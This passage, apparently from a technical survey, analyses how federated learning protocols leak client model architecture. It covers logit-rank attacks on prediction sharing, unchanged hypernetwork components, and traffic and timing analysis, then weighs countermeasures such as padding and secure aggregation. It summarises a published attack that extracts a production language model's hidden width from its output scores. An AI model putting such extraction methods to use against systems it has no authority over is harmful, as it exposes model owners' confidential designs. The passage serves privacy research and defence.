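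To find d this way, the server needs logits for more than d + 1 classes and more than d + 1 images. In FedMD, one round of 5,000 images is enough for most networks, but there are often too few classes. The final layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers, so d is 512. With ten classes, the rank can't exceed 10, which shows only that d is at least 9. With 1,000 classes, as in a system that recognises 1,000 people, the rank would normally be 513, which would reveal the width. The server still couldn't tell a ResNet-18 from a ResNet-34, which has the same width.

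Sending probabilities instead of logits would hardly help. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus one constant per image, and subtracting those constants raises the rank by at most 1.

Other clients see only the table of averaged logits, whose rank is at most the sum of the clients' widths plus 1. Three clients with widths of 512, 256 and 128 would produce a rank of up to 897, but so could many other combinations of widths.

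*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same algebra on language models, which suit the attack because they score every token in a vocabulary that is usually much larger than the width of the final layer. Rounding errors give almost any table full rank, so the attack computes the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. For a model with a width of 768, the attack gave 757, though an attacker might well guess 768 from that because it's a common width.

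The attack's use against prediction sharing is a deduction from work on language models. FedMD's experiments had too few classes for the attack to work on most image networks, and nobody seems to have tried it on a prediction-sharing protocol with enough classes.

### Unchanged parts of a hypernetwork

HAFL-GHN (Litany and colleagues), in which clients share a hypernetwork that generates their models' parameters, may leak the architecture in another way. The hypernetwork has a separate component for each type of layer. If a client's model has no layer of a given type, the gradient for that component is zero, and the client returns the component unchanged. The server can compare it with the version it sent and infer that the client doesn't use that type of layer.

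Each type includes the layer's dimensions, so a list of the types a client uses would reveal the sizes of its layers, but not their order or how often each type appears.

The part of the hypernetwork that reads the client's graph would leak too. Its first step has a separate column of weights for each type of node, and a column changes only if the client's graph contains that type. These types include operations without parameters, such as adding or concatenating the outputs of two layers, which have no component of their own.

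Some training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This wouldn't do much to hide an unused component, because all its weights would shrink by the same factor. Litany and colleagues tried weight decay when choosing their settings. With their learning rate of 0.009 and the strongest decay they tried, 0.0005, each step would multiply the unused weights by 0.9999955. The server would get back a scaled copy of what it sent, which is nearly as easy to recognise as an identical one.

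This is also a deduction, since Litany and colleagues didn't test for leakage. The four architectures in their main experiments seem to have used the same ten layer types, so the comparison wouldn't have distinguished them. The comparison would reveal more if the clients' designs differed substantially, which is when clients have the most reason to hide them.

### Countermeasures and their costs

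The simplest defence against counting bytes is padding, which adds meaningless bytes until every message has the same length. How much extra data this sends depends on the size of the model. Padding the 407,000-byte digit network to one megabyte would mean sending about two and a half times as much data, while padding a ResNet-18 from 46.8 to 50 megabytes would add only 7%.

Padding updates to a fixed size doesn't hide their timing. Shuvo and colleagues tested a defence that compressed updates where possible and padded them to 5 or 10 megabytes. Their attack identified no convolutional clients correctly at 5 megabytes, but it identified 85.2% of them at 10 megabytes and every recurrent client at both sizes. Overall, the attack was right 79.8% of the time, and the defence increased communication by between 14% and 89%. An eavesdropper could probably do better by training the attack's classifier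 on padded traffic.

To hide timing as well, clients would have to send their messages on a fixed schedule, even if they finished training early, and the schedule would have to be slow enough for the slowest client. In the *FLINT* tests, an undisturbed round took an average of 44 seconds for a convolutional client and 26 for a recurrent one, so making them look alike would lengthen the recurrent client's rounds by about 70%. *FLARE* suggests randomising the schedule but warns of added delay. Neither paper measured how well changes to timing would work.

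A device can also change its network identifier regularly so that an eavesdropper can't follow it for long. 5G devices already get a new identifier whenever they reconnect, but Shuvo and colleagues linked the old and new identifiers by their timing. In a ten-minute recording, they correctly matched all eight identifiers to three devices. This matching would be harder in a cell with hundreds of phones.

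Secure aggregation gives no protection against eavesdroppers who only measure traffic, because an encrypted update is at least as long as the original and arrives at the same time. It would help against a server that relies on individual clients' messages, as in HAFL-GHN and prediction sharing. In HAFL-GHN, the server would see only the combined hypernetwork, so an unchanged component would show that no client used that type of layer. In prediction sharing, the server would see only the averaged logits. Secure aggregation would require the clients to coordinate their messages and handle dropouts.

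A HAFL-GHN client could instead train the hypernetwork on a second, decoy architecture that contains the layer types its real model lacks, so that every component of the hypernetwork changes. This would require more computation, up to twice as much if the decoy is as large as the real model, though the extra training might also improve the shared hypernetwork.

Rounding the logits is easy but probably a weak defence. Suppose a client rounds 5,000 images' logits for 1,000 classes to the nearest 0.1. The rounding errors are close to random, so they spread thinly across all the directions in which the table can vary. By a standard estimate for random tables, a direction that comes from the model would still stand out if it contributed more than about 0.001 to a typical logit. Much coarser rounding might hide the width, but it would also remove information that the other clients learn from. A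 client that sends only its top label for each image gives the server no table of logits to analyse, but it also leaves out how confident its model is.

A client could also hide the width d of its final layer's input by making it so large that the number of classes limits the table's rank. With 1,000 classes, any d of 999 or more would give the table full rank, so the server would learn only that d is at least 999. Widening this input in a ResNet-18 from 512 to 999 would add 487,000 weights to the last layer, about 4% of the model, and more to the layer before it.
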